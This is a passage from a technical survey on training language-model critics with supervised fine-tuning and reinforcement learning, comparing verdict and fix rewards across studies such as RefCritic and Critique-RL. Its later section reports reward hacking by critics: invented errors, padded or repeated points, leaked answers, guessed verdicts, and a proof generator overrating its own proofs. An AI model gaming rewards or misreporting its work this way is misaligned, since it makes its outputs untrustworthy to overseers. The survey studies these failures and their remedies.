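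DeepCritic's RL started from a critic that SFT had already greatly improved. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL more directly by training judges from the same starting model with the same kind of automatic labels.

StepWiser judges a solution one chunk at a time. To label a chunk, the researchers sampled 16 continuations from the points before and after it. In the version shown below, a chunk counted as bad if the success rate after it was at most 80% of the rate before it. A chunk would therefore count as bad if the rate dropped from 60% to 30%, even though some continuations still succeeded. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

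| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, label only | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 23.1 | – |
| RL, label only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| RL, written reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

RL clearly beat SFT whether or not the judge wrote out its reasoning. The judge in the third row, trained with RL to output only a label, shows that RL can help even without long critiques. Written reasoning added just 2 points for the small judge but almost 13 for the larger one, perhaps because the larger model already reasons better.

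SFT on written reasoning did slightly worse here than SFT on labels alone, but in DeepCritic it raised F1 by 20 points. The quality of the examples probably explains much of the difference. DeepCritic learned from critiques by a model ten times its size, and that model's mistakes were filtered using human labels and a second check of every step. Xiong and colleagues used a fixed set of filtered critiques and found that the training loss soon stopped falling.

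How the labels were balanced and defined mattered almost as much as the training method. When 56.5% of the training chunks were labeled good, instead of half, the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it learned to approve chunks too often. With a simpler rule, which labeled a chunk good if any continuation succeeded, its F1 was 53.8.

Heimdall also skipped SFT on critiques. Shi and Jin trained a reasoning model with a verdict reward, which raised its accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. The second figure may be slightly too high because they also used AIME 2024 to choose the best version of the critic. On AIME 2025, which they kept for testing, accuracy was about 96% when they combined many verdicts on each solution by voting.

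SFT alone can also produce a high score, however. Rahman and colleagues used it to train a critic that averaged 65.7 on ProcessBench, close to DeepCritic's 66.3, although their critic had twice as many parameters. Careful selection of training critiques can therefore achieve much of what RL does, at least for locating errors.

### RefCritic: from verdicts to advice

After SFT, RefCritic's critiques barely helped the generator. Tang and colleagues then trained the critic with the verdict reward alone, and later with both the verdict and fix rewards.

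The table shows the Pass@1 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after refinement. As a control, the researchers also continued training with only the verdict reward, using the same settings as for the combined rewards.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| After SFT | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| SFT, then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
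| The same, then more verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| The same, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
| SFT, then both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |

The fix reward added 1.6 points to the generator's score on AIME 2025, 1.3 on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench, beyond what more training with the verdict reward alone would have added. On AIME 2025, for example, the score rose from 18.5% to 21.2% with the fix reward, but would have reached 19.6% with more verdict-only training. By this calculation, the verdict reward produced between 74% and 83% of RL's improvement over the SFT critic on the three sets.

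These differences are small. AIME has 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem. But the direction is consistent, and using both rewards from the start also beat the verdict reward alone on all three sets, by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

The results were weaker for the reasoning model R1-Qwen-14B. With a critic based on this model, the verdict reward raised Pass@1 from 51.3% to 55.1% on AIME 2025, from 71.4% to 73.5% on AIME 2024 and from 78.7% to 80.4% on OlympiadBench. Adding the fix reward changed these scores to 56.3%, 72.8% and 80.3%. The researchers ran no control for this model, so the only gain from this addition, 1.2 points on AIME 2025, could come from longer training. A reasoning model may work through the problem again regardless of what the critique recommends, in which case better advice would help less.

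### Why a verdict reward improves advice

The verdict reward produced most of RefCritic's gain in refinement, even though it doesn't measure whether the generator can use a critique. One explanation is that the generator revises an answer only when the critic rejects it, so a critic with more accurate verdicts causes fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones and gives the generator another attempt at more of its wrong answers.

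Better verdicts probably don't explain the whole gain. The Qwen critic's verdicts were already 80.6% accurate on AIME 2025 after SFT. If 14.4% of the answers tested were right, the critic must already have rejected at least 77% of the wrong ones, so RL had limited room to increase that share.

Tang and colleagues' filtering test takes a vote among the answers that the critic accepts, so it uses only the critic's verdicts. With 64 answers per problem, the verdict reward lowered the Qwen generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.4% to 22.4% and left it almost unchanged on AIME 2024. With eight answers, it raised accuracy by 1.5 and 1.3 points. Refinement gains were larger, at 3.5 and 3.9 points, which suggests that the critic's advice improved too.

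That would make sense if the critic has to find the actual error to judge an answer reliably. RefCritic's results on ProcessBench support this. Its training data had no labels for individual steps, but the Qwen critic scored 68.0 at locating the first wrong step, up from 49.7 before this training. The R1-Qwen critic rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Tang and colleagues don't report these scores after SFT alone, so part of the gain may come from SFT.

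Xiong and colleagues argue instead that labels for each step provide a much better training signal. Their best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9, compared with 43.9 for RL-TANGO, a model of the same size trained only on whether final answers were correct. RefCritic shows that a critic can also learn to locate errors from whole-answer rewards, although its critics were twice as large and were first trained on filtered critiques.

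The skill also carried over a little to other subjects. Although RefCritic was trained only on mathematics, RL raised Pass@1 after refinement on LiveCodeBench's programming problems by 1.4 points over SFT for the Qwen generator and 1.8 for R1-Qwen. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both generators ended up scoring less than one point higher than they did without a critic.

### Does longer reasoning explain the gain?

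RefCritic's critiques became much longer during RL. The Qwen critic's average rose from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the R1-Qwen critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign of more detailed analysis. But the longer critiques also require several times as much computation per answer, so comparing the critics before and after RL reflects a difference in computation as well as in training method.

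Critics do better when they write out their reasoning. *StepWiser*'s larger judge gained almost 13 points this way. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) tested one verifier on ProcessBench with and without a long chain of thought. Without it, the verifier used about 77.5% fewer tokens but generally had a lower F1.

But longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested how well models grade Olympiad proofs against a reference solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 84% of the time at both its default and its high reasoning setting, although the high setting cost four times as much. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did improve considerably with more reasoning, though.

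*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) studied models that solve problems rather than criticise solutions. When two solutions followed the same plan, the longer one was generally no more likely to be right. If the same holds for critics, a longer critique helps when it adds checks but not when it describes the same checks in more words.

The timing of changes in Heimdall's training also suggests that longer critiques aren't the main cause of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose quickly at first, while the length of the critiques only fluctuated. The critiques grew steadily later, when accuracy was improving more slowly. Shi and Jin think the critic first made easy improvements and then needed more reasoning for the hardest cases.

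Some of the growth could even be a side effect of the algorithm. The original version of GRPO divides each critique's contribution by its length, so a token in critique $c_i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|c_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|c_i|$ the number of tokens. Each token of a failed critique with 4,000 tokens therefore receives only an eighth of the penalty that it would in one with 500. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this makes wrong outputs longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the same division favours short outputs when they are right, and that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO. On that account, the formula is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in a critic that is usually right.

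Neither RefCritic nor DeepCritic limits the RL critic to the length of the SFT critic's output, which would be the most direct test. DeepCritic offers a rough substitute by also having critics vote over eight critiques of each solution. This used about eight times as many tokens but raised the untrained critic's average F1 only from 34.1 to 37.2. The RL critic scored 67.1 with a single critique and 70.5 with eight. Voting isn't the same as one long chain of thought, but extra computation alone gave the untrained critic only a small part of the gain from training.

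## Why can a critic rewarded only for fixes still judge badly?

A fix reward depends on the generator's second answer, so a critic can earn more of it by approving or rejecting answers more often, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues ran into this problem when training small critics on math problems, and designed Critique-RL to prevent it. Their critic first learns to give correct verdicts, then to give advice that leads to fixes.

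### Too cautious or too aggressive

The first experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model for both the generator and the critic. The researchers fine-tuned the generator to solve problems and to revise its answers in response to critiques, then left it unchanged. They trained the critic with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning (RL) using one of three rewards: the plain fix reward, the change in correctness, or the correction reward, which gives 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one.

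Under the fix reward and the change-in-correctness reward, the generator spoiled fewer right answers as training went on, but it hardly repaired more wrong ones. The critic had become too cautious and encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. Under the correction reward, the generator repaired more wrong answers, but it spoiled right ones almost as often as before because the critic's advice was aggressive.

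Under all three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other. A cautious critic approves more right answers but also more wrong ones, while an aggressive critic rejects more of both.

As expected, the first two rewards behaved alike, since subtracting the first answer's score leaves the average update unchanged. The correction reward behaved differently, probably because Critique-RL's algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), does not divide by the standard deviation, the step that cancels the 0.2 under GRPO.

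### How the fix reward shifts verdicts

Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards neglect judgment because they depend only on the generator's answers. An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the generator's refinements are right this often:

| First answer | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong | 5% | 15% |

The critic doesn't know whether the first answer is right, but its reading of the answer suggests a probability $p$ that it is. If the answer is right, approval raises the expected fix reward by 0.30. If the answer is wrong, rejection raises it by 0.10. Approval therefore pays better when

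$$0.30\,p > 0.10\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.25.$$

The critic gets the most reward by approving any answer with more than a 25% chance of being right, including many that are probably wrong. Under the correction reward, keeping a right answer is worth only a fifth as much, so the 0.30 becomes 0.06. This raises the cut-off to 62.5%, and the critic rejects some answers that are probably right. A verdict reward puts the cut-off at 50%, whatever the generator does.

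Moving the cut-off only trades mistakes on right answers for mistakes on wrong ones, or the reverse, without making the critic better at finding errors. This pattern appears in the GSM8K experiments. Which way the reward pushes the cut-off depends on the generator. If the generator repaired most rejected answers and rarely spoiled right ones, even the plain fix reward would favour rejection.

There are also wrong answers that the generator cannot fix. The critic's reward is 0 whether it rejects or approves such an answer, so it gets no training in recognising the error. Meanwhile, it keeps learning from right answers that approval is safe, and it may apply that lesson to wrong answers that look similar.

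Even when the generator can sometimes fix an answer, the reward signal is weak. In the example, if one critique rejects a wrong answer and another approves it, the rejection earns more only about 14% of the time, the approval earns more about 4% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Under a verdict reward, the rejection would always earn more.

Models that respond to criticism can have a similar problem. When Xu and colleagues rewarded ReCrit's 9-billion-parameter model for its final answer alone, the share of answers it corrected rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, but the share it changed from right to wrong also rose, from 2.68% to 3.72%. The model had learned to change its answers more often, with almost no net benefit.

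### Verdicts first, then fixes

Critique-RL first trains the critic for 500 steps with the verdict reward and a penalty for drifting from the SFT critic. It then trains the critic for another 500 steps with the fix reward plus $\beta_1$ times the verdict reward. In this second stage, the penalty is for drifting from the critic produced by the first stage, which helps preserve its judgment.

The verdict reward pulls the cut-off back towards 50%. In the example above, the cut-off would move from 25% to 37.5% if $\beta_1$ were 0.2, and to about 45% if $\beta_1$ were 0.9. The paper gives 0.2 in its main description of the experiments and 0.9 in its sensitivity analysis.

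The order of the stages should also make the fix reward more informative, because by the second stage the critic correctly rejects more of the wrong answers. When several critiques of the same answer all reject it, any difference in how often they lead to a fix must come from their advice or from luck.

A verdict reward can also go wrong if the training data are unbalanced. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a critic trained this way soon tended to call every solution false. If most training solutions are wrong and the critic can't tell which ones are right, rejecting them all is the easiest way to be right most of the time.

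Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, avoid this with a balanced verdict reward for critics of web pages. The critic says which of a page's requirements the code meets, and a browser tests them. If $a_{\text{pass}}$ is the critic's accuracy on requirements that the page meets and $a_{\text{fail}}$ its accuracy on the others, the reward is

$$D = a_{\text{pass}} + a_{\text{fail}} - 1.$$

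When a page has both kinds of requirement, a critic that always gives the same verdict scores zero, however common either kind is.

### Five ways to train the same critic

Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with four other methods, using the same base model and the same fixed generator:

- **SFT** used 6,000 critiques from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, selected because they led to correct refinements.
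- **STaR** repeats this kind of selection. The critic writes new critiques, and the researchers fine-tune it on those that led to correct refinements.
- **Retroformer** and **CTRL** use RL with rewards based on the refinement, the first with PPO and the second with GRPO.

All the RL critics and the STaR critic started from SFT. Xie and colleagues designed CTRL for code, so its results here come from a rerun on mathematics. The table shows accuracy after refinement and verdict accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter models, in percent. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

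| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdicts on MATH | Verdicts on GSM8K | Verdicts on AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90 | 66.03 | 50.00 | – | – | – |
| SFT | 44.24 | 69.14 | 46.46 | 66.51 | 76.34 | 61.97 |
| STaR | 44.38 | 71.95 | 50.39 | 66.97 | 74.79 | 66.13 |
| Retroformer | 44.54 | 70.51 | 51.18 | 65.11 | 77.59 | 58.44 |
| CTRL | 46.14 | 70.58 | 53.54 | 69.29 | 76.71 | 62.20 |
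| Critique-RL | 48.60 | 75.89 | 56.69 | 82.80 | 87.44 | 69.92 |

On MATH, Retroformer and CTRL, which use RL with a plain fix reward, beat SFT by only 0.3 and 1.9 points, while Critique-RL beat it by 4.4. SFT accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points that Critique-RL added to the generator's own score. The experiment had no control in which the generator revised its answers without a critique, so some of those 7.3 points may come from giving it a second attempt.

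The fix reward beat SFT by more on AQuA, by 4.7 points for Retroformer and 7.1 for CTRL. But the SFT critic had made the generator worse on AQuA, so about half or more of this gain only made up for that loss. The scores are also consistent with a test of 254 questions, where 7.1 points is 18 questions.

On MATH and GSM8K, STaR did about as well as the critics rewarded for fixes, though it uses only repeated supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of the fix signal on these datasets didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

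The verdict scores show that the other methods taught their critics little about judging. Only 36.9% of the first answers on MATH were right, so a critic that always answered "incorrect" would score 63.1%. Retroformer's critic scored just 2 points above that, and Critique-RL's scored almost 20 points above it.

The 7-billion-parameter models gave a similar picture:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdicts on MATH |
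|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | – |
| SFT | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| STaR | 54.06 | 80.52 | 57.87 | 69.71 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 68.03 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

Critique-RL beat CTRL by 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K, but by only about two questions on AQuA. On MATH, STaR slightly outperformed both methods that reward the critic only for fixes.

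### What each stage contributed

The researchers also removed or changed parts of Critique-RL. These results are for the 3-billion-parameter critic.

| Version | MATH | Verdicts on MATH | AQuA | Verdicts on AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Second stage without verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
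| Second stage with change in correctness | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Second stage with correction reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

On MATH, the first stage improved verdict accuracy by 12 points over SFT but improved the generator's accuracy by only 1.7. The generator was still slightly less accurate than with CTRL, whose verdicts were much worse. The second stage added 2.7 points to the generator's accuracy. The first stage produced less than two fifths of RL's total gain in generator accuracy over SFT on MATH, but about four fifths on AQuA.

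Unlike RefCritic's, this experiment had no control with a longer first stage, so part of the second stage's gain could come from extra training. The generator's accuracy was still rising when the first stage ended, from 45.2% at step 400 to 45.9% at step 500.

When the second stage used only the fix reward, without the verdict reward and the drift penalty, it lowered verdict accuracy on AQuA from 68.2% to 61.6%. This undid the first stage's improvement and returned accuracy to about its level after SFT. On MATH, accuracy fell by only 1 point.

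In theory, rewarding the change in correctness gives the same average update as the plain fix reward, so the difference between their results is a rough measure of chance. That difference is 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. Except for the loss of verdict accuracy without the verdict reward and drift penalty, the other AQuA differences in the table are about as small, so they are weak evidence about which parts matter.

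A second round of both stages raised the 3-billion-parameter critic's MATH results further, to 51.0% after refinement and 86.5% for verdicts. It also doubled the amount of RL, and again there was no control to show how much of the gain came from repeating the stages in this order.

### Better verdicts and better advice

To test the advice more directly, Xi and colleagues used a perfect verifier to decide which answers needed revision. The generator revised only wrong answers, so any gain came from repairs. On MATH, it reached 48.4% accuracy with the SFT critic, 48.2% with Retroformer, 50.2% with CTRL and 53.3% with Critique-RL. This means it repaired about 18% of its wrong answers with the SFT or Retroformer critic, 21% with CTRL and 26% with Critique-RL.

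Retroformer's fix reward therefore hadn't improved the critic's advice on MATH. Critique-RL improved it the most, which supports the idea that learning to recognise errors also helps a critic explain them. The test may not isolate advice completely, because a critique that wrongly praises an answer gives the generator little help in correcting it, even if the verifier has flagged it.

The verifier raised Critique-RL's result on MATH by 4.7 points and the SFT critic's by 4.2. Critique-RL's verdicts were more accurate, but its mistaken ones still lowered its score by at least as much as the SFT critic's did, perhaps because missing an error does more harm when the critic could have given good advice about it.

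The researchers also had GPT-4o review 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led to successful repairs, and it found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them. In the other 3.8%, the generator repaired an answer that the critic had wrongly approved, so this kind of lucky success was uncommon in the trained system. The sample left out critiques that failed, so it can't show how often their verdicts were correct.

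### How well the results hold up elsewhere

Critique-RL also led on two problem sets outside its training data. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 85.1% for CTRL. On TheoremQA, which requires university-level theorems, it raised accuracy from 19.4% to 21.4%, only 0.3 points above CTRL.

On GSM8K with Meta's Llama3.2-3B, Critique-RL's verdicts were 9 points more accurate than CTRL's, but accuracy after refinement was only 0.75 points higher.

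On hard problems, the critics approved most of the wrong answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on a broader set of questions and tested it on AIME 2025, where the generator got 6.67% of its answers right. The SFT critic's verdict accuracy was also 6.67%, the same as if it had approved every answer. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy to 30.1%, which means the critic still missed at least two thirds of the wrong answers. Answer accuracy after refinement was 7.5% with the SFT critic and 8.5% with Critique-RL.

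Xi and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. Retroformer, CTRL and Critique-RL each use a different algorithm as well as a different reward, and Critique-RL trains in two stages. The paper also reports the best results from each run, which can exaggerate performance if they were chosen by test score. In the published record for MATH, at least, the best accuracy came at the final step.

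In the sensitivity analysis, changing $\beta_1$ from 0.90 to 0.88 or 0.92 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 1.3 and 1.2 points, respectively. Such a small change should hardly matter, so the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs. If so, picking the best setting would make the main result slightly too high. But even the worst of the six alternative settings scored 74.2%, still 3.6 points above CTRL.

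Xi and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on 12,000 example refinements, so it had learned to act on critiques. This training may matter more for other uses, since a generator without it might benefit less from critiques.

Meng and colleagues reran Critique-RL on web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as both critic and fixed generator. On WebRise, a benchmark of interactive pages, Critique-RL scored 33.8 after revision, while the untrained model scored 32.8 when it criticised and revised its own pages. On WebGen-Bench, Critique-RL scored 28.5 and the untrained model 31.1. Meng and colleagues had to adapt Critique-RL to a new task, and they were comparing it with their own competing method, as Xi and colleagues were when they tested CTRL.

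Their own system trains one model to write pages, criticise them and revise them. They tried four rewards for the critic's part, where the fix reward is the improvement in the page's test score:

| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Fix only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
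| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Verdict, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Training on verdicts first gave the best final pages on both benchmarks, as in Critique-RL. But the model trained this way also wrote better first pages, and revision improved them by only 2.4 and 4.7 points. With the fix reward alone, revision added 3.7 and 11.9 points, though the first pages were worse and left more to repair. The lead from training on verdicts first therefore came from better first pages here, since revision added less.

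## How do critics exploit their rewards, and what prevents it?

A critic can earn a high reward without criticising well, because most rewards depend on its verdict or on the generator's next answer, not on whether its criticism is true. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Some exploits have better evidence than others. Padding, where a critic lists too many points or repeats them, is the clearest case from training, apart from the over-cautious and over-aggressive verdicts that a fix reward can cause. Researchers have also found an ordinary reasoning model leaking answers in its critiques, and have measured how often models reach right verdicts for wrong reasons. Concerns about invented errors and faulty checkers rest more on argument than on training runs.

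### Invented errors

A reward based only on the verdict gives a critique the same score whether the error it cites is real or invented. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of a wrong answer. Two find the actual error, three reject the answer because of an error that doesn't exist, and three approve it. Under GRPO, all five rejections get an advantage of about +0.77, so training reinforces the invented errors as strongly as the real one.

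Shao and colleagues identified this weakness while training DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its verifier, the critic, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then scores the proof. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on the format and the score, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing problems that did not exist. The researchers call this a critical vulnerability but don't count how often it happened.

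Their remedy was meta-verification, in which a second model rates the critique itself. To train this meta-verifier, experts read the verifier's analyses and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the problems were real and justified the score. The researchers then used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the meta-verifier to predict these ratings. Finally, they trained the verifier with the product of three rewards:

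$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the score is to the expert's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. In the example above, the three critiques with invented errors would lose their whole reward if the meta-verifier detected that the errors were invented. The two sound critiques would then get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58.

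The average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Measuring only score accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

However, the meta-verifier produced both ratings, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy it. The average would also have risen if the verifier had merely learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier accepts, so expert ratings would be a better test.

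Some indirect support comes from how Shao and colleagues later labelled new proofs automatically. They collected many analyses of each proof and kept a reported problem only if most meta-verifications confirmed it. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they found in quality checks that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. But each label combined many analyses, so it should be more reliable than any single analysis.

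Meta-verification also discourages a model from overrating its own work. When DeepSeek's proof generator assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 0.76 of the reward on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. The self-assessment's reward is again the accuracy of its score multiplied by a meta-verification rating. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect, but 0.24 if it scores the proof 0 and describes the real flaws. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1.

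### Padding

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw two kinds of padding develop during training. Their models compare two answers to a request, write a critique and pick the better answer. The same exploits could arise wherever a reward counts the points in a critique, including in specialised critics of code or mathematics, which these models are not.

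The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had explained their preferences in writing. Another language model compared the points in each generated critique with the points a person had made. At first, the reward was recall, the share of the person's points that the critique also made. The trained model learned to make far too many criticisms. Its reward rose during training, but its benchmark results got worse.

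The researchers then switched to the usual F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critique's points that match the person's. Suppose the person made two points and the critique makes ten, including those two. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 20%, so F1 is 33%. The model earned the extra reward only if F1 was above 50%. Some padding can still earn the reward, because a critique that makes both of the person's points and three others has an F1 of 57%.

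In longer runs, the model learned to repeat the same points. Its responses became extremely long, its reward for matching the human critique kept rising, and its choices between answers became less accurate.

A critic can raise its F1 by repeating a good point if the checker counts every copy. Suppose a critique makes one of the person's two points and one bad point. Precision and recall are both 50%, which isn't enough to earn the reward. If the critique states the good point three times, three of its four points match, so precision rises to 75% and F1 to 60%. The researchers therefore instructed the comparison model to look for repeated arguments first.

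### Answer leakage

A critic receives a fix reward when the generator's refinement is correct, even if the generator copied the answer from the critique. Yang and colleagues found this problem when comparing DeepCritic with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They told the reasoning model to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the solution and gave the correct answer.

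Its critiques raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 from 74.0% to 80.0%, while DeepCritic's raised it to 77.2%. Yang and colleagues listed this result separately because it partly reflects the critic's own problem-solving ability. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the generator, the gap between the two critics was smaller, 83.4% to 82.0%.

The reasoning model had not been trained as a critic on a fix reward, so it didn't learn to leak answers from one. Leakage can occur even when the instructions forbid it, and if a critic leaked answers during RL, a fix reward would reinforce the habit.

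RefCritic and CTRL each take a precaution, but neither rules out leakage:

- **RefCritic's filter** removes critiques that risk revealing the solution from the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The critic starts RL with better habits, but filtering these examples can't stop it from leaking answers later, when doing so can earn a fix reward.
- **CTRL's instruction** tells the critic not to write out the solution. The fix reward doesn't depend on whether the critic obeys, so a critique that breaks the rule still earns 1 if the revised program passes its tests.

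Partial leakage is harder to prevent. A critique can describe a complete algorithm in words, so that the generator only has to write the code. CTRL's advice to count substrings with nested loops came close to this. Banning such advice would also remove useful criticism, since some programs do need a different method.

One possible test is to give the generator the problem and the critique, but not its own first answer. If it succeeds about as often as it does when it also sees that answer, the critique probably contains most of the solution.

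### Guessed verdicts

A verdict reward, like the basic filter for SFT examples, accepts lucky guesses. Surface cues are a more serious problem, because a critic that relies on them can do better than chance without finding any errors. For instance, Shi and Jin's Heimdall did worse when its training data let it judge answers by the problem's difficulty.

Critics often reach the right verdict but give bad reasons for it. On HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues estimated that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Models solving mathematics problems rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, probably because a numerical answer is much harder to guess. The estimates for critiques may be too high because they depend on similarity to a human critique, which may leave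 out valid points that the model makes.

Training on verdicts alone seems to encourage empty critiques. Wang and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether the reward also covered the critique. The model trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for the other model. It also relied more on generic praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive", and less on specific criticisms such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".

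Mathematical proofs give firmer evidence, because experts can mark where an argument fails. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 proofs that other models had written and experts had annotated. The table shows how often four of the eleven models rejected invalid proofs, and how often they did so for reasons that matched the experts'.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
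|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had poor reasons. Across all eleven models, the average score fell by 12.3 percentage points when the reasons counted too. These are general-purpose models, so the results show how often a correct verdict comes with poor reasons, but they don't show how RL changes a critic.

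The closest evidence that critics may learn to guess during RL comes from a model that solves problems instead of criticising answers. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained this model on multiple-choice logic questions. Its accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but not on the test questions, because it had learned to guess without reasoning correctly. A critic that gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" has even fewer options to guess from.

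The researchers also tried to detect these guesses. For each response, their method computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. It sorts the responses into two groups based on these changes, and an expert, played by a language model in the experiments, labels each group after reading 16 examples. The method reached an F1 of about 80% on the logic questions, compared with about 40% for a 72-billion-parameter model that only read the reasoning. Reading critiques may therefore not reliably catch a critic that guesses.

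Asking for the first wrong step makes guessing harder, but it doesn't rule out false explanations, as DeepCritic's critiques showed.

### Faulty checkers

Verdict and fix rewards also depend on the program that decides which answers are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four such programs for mathematics on 4,990 reference answers, rewritten in ways that kept their meaning. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

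Most of the mistakes had little to do with mathematics. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, stray spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Even a full stop at the end could get an answer rejected. Another program accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

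Xin's rewrites were artificial, so these rates don't predict how often the programs fail in practice. Xin also didn't train any models, so the harm to critics is a risk that Xin didn't measure.

A faulty answer checker could reward a critic for inventing errors. Suppose a program rejects a right answer because it ends with a full stop. Seven of eight critiques correctly approve the answer, and one invents an error. Only the critique with the invented error earns the verdict reward, so it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the seven accurate critiques get −0.38. Writing more critiques doesn't help, because the same wrong label applies to all of them. Under a fix reward, the critic could earn credit just for telling the generator to delete the full stop.

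Tests for code can fail in similar ways. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues removed almost 30% of the problems in the original collection, partly because of malformed tests. A wrong program can still pass if the remaining tests have gaps.

### A study that found no reward hacking

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports no evidence of reward hacking. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and criticise each step as it went. During RL, they gave the model a critique reward if its verdict on the final answer was right, and applied this reward only to the words of the critiques. This should keep the model from earning the reward by writing answers that are easy to judge.

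The researchers checked for reward hacking in two ways. First, they compared how often the model called its work wrong with how often it was wrong. Of its final answers, 29% were wrong and the model rejected 21%. Of its steps, GPT-5 mini marked 19% as wrong and the model rejected 23%. Second, they cited an example in which the critique caught a false formula in a lottery problem.

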